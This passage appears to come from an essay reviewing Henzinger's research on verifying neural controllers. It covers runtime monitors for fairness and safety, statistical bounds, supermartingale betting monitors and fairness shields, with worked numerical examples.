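If P(H) is 1, then P(E) equals P(E | H), and P(H | E) is 1 whatever the evidence. Anyone certain of H can therefore learn nothing more about it. Lee also argues that people invented logic and mathematics because they help with prediction, and that the certainty they give cannot be about systems that exhibit intelligence.

The learner-verifier loop suggests a reply, although it is a reconstruction and Henzinger does not give it in the abstracts of these talks. The learner can make mistakes because it revises its networks after every counterexample. Only the verifier has to be certain, and it applies fixed rules of arithmetic without learning anything. *LLM2Cert* (2026), which uses a large language model to propose certificates, supports part of this reply. It observes that "soundness rests on the final verifier", so the language model can propose wrong certificates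 as long as the verifier reliably rejects them.

This reply defeats the argument from Bayes' theorem. The verifier establishes a mathematical fact about particular weights and equations, and no later observation could make that fact false. But if the controller keeps learning, its weights change, so the guarantee lapses and the verifier has to check it again. The verifier may also have proved something slightly different from what the engineer wanted. *LLM2Cert* warns that numerical approximations and excluded regions can change the statement that a certificate proves. Lechner and colleagues mention earlier work on stability that excluded a neighbourhood of the target point.

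Lee's other argument, that the certainty is about a model, is harder to dismiss. The engineer supplies the model's equations and noise, and the real system may behave differently. Researchers have begun to check certificates during operation too, as in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026). Lee could also accept every proof described here and still doubt that balancing a pendulum takes much intelligence.

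But Henzinger's claim is narrower than the one Lee attacks. At ICALP he proposed formal guarantees for "an important class of AI systems such as robots and autopilots". Engineers can often describe such machines with a modest number of physical variables, equations of motion and a region to avoid. Nobody has equations that predict what a chatbot's user will do with an answer, and nobody can mark out the unsafe region for a chatbot.

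## Independent monitors that watch software while it runs

Henzinger spent most of his career on proofs that cover every possible run of a system. In the 2023 interview with Könighofer, he says his main focus has since moved to runtime verification, which he and many others had wrongly regarded as a "poor man's version of verification". He now sees both a practical need for it and "much interesting theory to be done". The practical need comes from the limits of certificates. Nobody can yet fully verify an ordinary drone, but a monitor can check its behavior during flight.

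The European Research Council funds this work through Henzinger's VAMOS grant of about €2.45 million, which runs from 2022 to the end of 2026. According to ISTA's *VAMOS*, computers now have enough processors for every "decision maker" to have its own "decision checker", a separate program that watches it in real time and warns or intervenes when something goes wrong.

In *Software needs Watchdogs*, the abstract of a talk in Singapore, Henzinger (2025) argues that only third-party monitors increase trust in the software they watch. Their builders therefore cannot insert measuring code into its source. He also argues that monitors need low overhead to be widely accepted, so a monitor has to settle for a best effort whenever a complete check would slow the software down.

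The claim about trust is too strong. A bank could publish the code of its own monitor for outsiders to inspect, which would surely add some trust. But a monitor written by the team behind the lending software may contain the same mistakes, and the bank has an interest in a good result. An outside monitor, however, can check only the decisions the bank reveals, so its results are no more trustworthy than that record. The claim about cost is a prediction about what engineers will accept, and it is probably truer of web servers than of aircraft.

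Henzinger's group has also built software for such monitors. In *VAMOS*, Chalupa, Mühlböck and colleagues (2023) describe a prototype that connects monitors to various sources of events. They tested it on data races, bugs in which two threads of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one changes it. They conclude that monitors built with it can be useful and efficient. *Run-Time Monitoring*, a project summary by one of the co-authors, recommends the approach as a cost-effective way to gain confidence in software from "untrusted vendors".

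### One run instead of all of them

Static verification checks whether any run of a program can reach a bad state, while monitoring checks whether the specification allows the run observed so far. Henzinger calls these reachability and membership queries, and the membership query is usually far easier to answer. The braking car's monitor only has to compare the current margin with 3 metres, and that check stays the same if a neural network is driving. However, finding no violation on one drive does not guarantee that later drives will meet the specification.

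Monitors also allow what Henzinger calls "cost-precision-confidence trade-offs". Suppose a server handles 10,000 requests in a second, and the monitor can check only 2,000 of them, chosen at random. It can still estimate the average response time, with a margin of error, but it can't reliably find the maximum, because it has an 80% chance of missing the slowest request. Best-effort monitoring therefore suits some specifications much better than others.

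### How sure a fairness monitor can be

Suppose a monitor watches a bank that has accepted 60% of applicants from group A and 50% from group B. The observed gap is 10 points, but the monitor is supposed to estimate the gap between the underlying probabilities of acceptance. If those probabilities are fixed and the decisions are independent, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. With n applicants in a group, the observed rate is within

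√(ln(2/α) / 2n)

of the true probability, except with a chance of at most α. An earlier paper from the group, *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (2023), runs one such estimate for each group and splits the permitted error between them. For 95% confidence in the gap, each group gets α = 2.5%. With 1,000 people in each group, each rate is accurate to 4.7 points, so the gap is 10 ± 9.4 points. With 100 people in each group it is 10 ± 29.6, and the monitor cannot even tell which group the bank favours.

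Halving the error takes four times as many applicants. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases the error with 1,000 people per group to 10.9 points, and the interval includes zero again. The 2023 paper notes that the two groups are statistically independent, which permits a tighter bound and reduces the 9.4-point error to about 6.1 points.

These figures hold for a single report at a time chosen in advance. A monitor that reports after every decision needs a stronger bound, because each report is another chance to be wrong. Twenty independent reports, each with a 5% chance of error, have a 64% chance of including at least one error. Successive reports from one monitor overlap heavily, so the risk grows more slowly, but Cano and colleagues point out that an error is almost certain over an infinite run. They instead use a wider interval that, with 95% probability, is correct throughout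 the run. The table applies their formula to the bank.

| Applicants per group | Error of a single report (points) | Error when reporting continuously (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 29.6 | ± 59.1 |
| 1,000 | ± 9.4 | ± 19.6 |
| 10,000 | ± 3.0 | ± 6.4 |

A monitor that reports continuously therefore needs just over 4,000 applicants per group, rather than about 880, to establish that a 10-point gap is real.

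Monitors that assume fixed probabilities can also be wrong when those probabilities change. Cano and colleagues describe a process that uses one coin for a long time, then switches to another with the opposite bias. A monitor designed for a single coin would report a lasting bias with high confidence, although heads and tails balance out in the end. A bank that alternates between strict and generous periods could cause the same error. The group has monitors for such changing systems, but using them requires knowing how quickly the system moves between its states.

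The number of people observed, rather than computing time, limits a fairness monitor. In experiments on lending and college admissions, Henzinger and colleagues' monitors took less than a millisecond to update after each observation.

### Warning before the damage is done

These fairness monitors are passive and can only raise warnings. A late warning may still help the bank's next applicants, but it can't protect passengers from a crash that has already happened, so a monitor for a machine has to predict danger.

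Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, do this for controllers that come with a learned barrier function, a certificate that separates safe states from unsafe ones. They don't check the certificate everywhere before deployment. Their monitor checks it during operation, only where the system could soon go:

1. The monitor reads the current state and calculates a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time. It needs limits on the control inputs, such as the maximum thrust, but no access to the controller.
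2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the monitor waits for the next reading.
3. Otherwise, it checks the certificate's conditions along the part of the safety boundary inside the region. It works through one on-off pattern of the certificate's ReLU units at a time, because the network is linear within each pattern.
4. If a condition fails, the monitor raises an alarm and a fail-safe can take over.

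The monitor raises the alarm in time if it looks ahead by at least the fail-safe's reaction time plus two intervals between readings, and if each check finishes within one interval. If the fail-safe takes 2 seconds to react and readings arrive every 0.1 seconds, the monitor has to look at least 2.2 seconds ahead.

This saves a lot of work. A grid with 100 points along each of six variables has 10¹² points, whereas a path that crosses the space once needs only about 100. The monitor also checks a region around the path, so the actual saving is smaller but still large.

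Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another satellite, with three variables for position and three for velocity. A static verifier needed 50 seconds to prove a certificate with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. It ran out of time after two hours on one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The satellite's controller acts every 100 milliseconds, and the monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when looking 20 seconds ahead. For the certificate that the static verifier could not check in time, the monitor found violations in 5 of 323 test runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when looking 20 seconds ahead.

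The alarms in those 164 runs mean only that the certificate no longer guarantees safety in that region, not that accidents occurred, because the region includes states that the controller might never choose to enter. Looking further ahead gives earlier warnings but causes more interruptions. Henzinger and colleagues also concede that a fail-safe may react too late if the system is already near the edge of the safe region. Somebody also has to provide the fail-safe. Braking usually works for a car, but an aircraft needs something else because it can't stop in mid-air.

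### When the model is wrong or missing

The satellite monitor still predicts the satellite's motion from a model, as the static proofs do. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, regards this dependence as a basic weakness of formal verification for AI. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that if an AI system is proved safe relative to a model of the world, somebody must still show that the model matches reality. One proposal he criticises would require DNA synthesis machines to verify that the DNA they produce is safe for humans. He says this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists do not know what all human DNA does.

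Henzinger's group offers a partial reply: monitor the model itself. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) uses "alignment" to mean how well a probabilistic model fits the real system, not whether an AI system shares human values. Before each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next state. The monitor then observes which state occurs and scores the prediction.

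One such score, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors of the predicted probabilities. Suppose a model predicts that the car's brakes will grip at full strength in 90% of braking steps. If they do, the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and if they don't, it is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. On a dry road where the model is right, the average is 0.18. On an icy road where the brakes grip at full strength only 60% of the time, it rises to 0.66. But even a perfect model of the icy road would average 0.48, because the road is less predictable. A high score alone therefore doesn't prove that a model is bad. Henzinger and colleagues offer a second monitor that compares the model with a reference model on the same observations.

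They tested the comparison on eight benchmark systems with deliberately corrupted models. When the corruption made likely transitions unlikely and vice versa, the monitor reached a decision after 29 to 78 observations on average. With milder random errors, it decided 28 of 32 comparisons, after 63 to 562 observations on average. In three of the other four, it could not distinguish the corrupted model from the true system within 1,000 observations. Each update took about a quarter of a millisecond, even with a million possible next states.

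A good average can also hide an important error. In one of the paper's examples, the model omits a transition out of a region that is supposed to be inescapable, so it gives a 90% chance of staying safe when the real system always ends up in the unsafe state. The group proposes giving such transitions more weight in the score, but this works only if the engineer knows in advance which transitions the guarantee depends on.

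*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, an October 2026 paper by Giacobbe, Henzinger, Kueffner, Yu and Žikelić, tests a certificate directly against the deployed system. It extends the work on the satellite monitor to random systems. Without randomness, a single step can show that a certificate has failed to decrease as required. In a random system, the certificate only has to decrease on average, so one step without the required decrease may be due to chance.

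The monitor therefore places imaginary bets against the certificate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes part of it on each step. If the certificate is valid, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, so the wealth is itself a supermartingale and has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% over a run of any length.

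In the paper's example, a robot climbs a hill in small steps, and its certificate remains valid if it slips back at most a quarter of the time. The monitor scores each slip as +3/4 and each forward step as −1/4. With a stake of one half, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step by 0.875. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the wealth stays constant on average. If it slips half the time, the wealth typically reaches 20 after 30 to 35 steps.

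Small violations are much harder to detect. When the team weakened a standard linear controller by 5%, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but the monitors detected this in only 12 to 19 of 50 runs. At 20%, the monitors detected the violation in all 50. A betting strategy that gives more weight to past observations from nearby states works better for local violations. Across the control benchmarks, it raised the share of runs with an alarm from about 30% to 84%. For neural controllers, the share rose from 11% to 43%.

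These monitors answer part of Hatfield-Dodds's objection, because they can show that a model or certificate no longer fits the system. They also avoid his complaint that neural networks with billions of parameters are far too large to verify, since the monitors don't use the network's weights. But they need a model whose predictions they can score, and nobody has one that predicts what an arbitrary DNA sequence will do in a human body. They also need dozens or thousands of observations to learn from errors. Ice on the road may show up during gentle braking, before an emergency, but a dangerous DNA sequence may do its harm the first time a machine makes it.

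### Monitors that step in

Statistical monitors can be slow even when they work. In a heating benchmark from the October paper, the best monitor needed a median of 732 observations to detect the stronger of two faults. That delay is acceptable for heating a building, but a drone taking ten readings a second would fly for about 73 seconds with an invalid certificate. Letting the monitor change the system's decisions is another way to avoid a late warning. Such a monitor is called a *shield*.

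*Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) begins with two companies that bid equally for advertising space, so each should get about half of it. Suppose the platform picks company A 65% of the time, but A's share may not exceed 60%. A simple shield reverses only the choices that would push A's share over 60%, so the share stays within the limit but close to it. An energy shield reverses choices at random, and more often as the share moves further from 50%. If A's share so far is m, the shield might reverse a choice of A with probability 4(m − 0.5)², which is 4% at a share of 60% and 16% at 70%.

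That formula is too weak for this platform, because A's share would settle at about 61.5%. Cano and colleagues prove exactly how strong the shield has to be. To bring the share down to 50%, it must reverse 23% of the choices of A once the share reaches that level, or 15% of all choices. No shield can do this with fewer reversals, since the platform on its own chooses A 15 percentage points more often than the target allows.

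They also tried energy shields on lending, income and criminal-justice data, aiming for a small gap between two groups' acceptance rates. The average gap at the end was 2.6 points, compared with 3.6 and 7.2 for two earlier shields. The energy shield reversed about 25 of 500 decisions, while the shield that left a gap of 7.2 points reversed 6. The choice between them depends on whether the smaller gap justifies the extra reversals.

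The guarantees weaken when the decision maker's acceptance rate changes. If the rate is fixed but unknown, the shield can estimate it and still reach the target in the long run. If the rate keeps changing unpredictably, the shield can only keep the average within a range. For the gentle formula above, that range is 25% to 75%, so a company that paid for half the space might average only 25%. A steeper formula narrows the range by intervening more.

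Interventions also affect individuals. In lending, the shield may refuse an applicant the bank would have accepted, based on the applicant's group, the average so far and a random draw. The shield corrects a statistic about groups, so an applicant with the same record might have got the loan a week earlier.

Fairness is also an easier test for shields than car safety, because it is measured as an average, so later decisions can make up for earlier ones. A crash can't be undone, so a car's shield has to override the right action the first time, which requires a reliable prediction of where the car is going.
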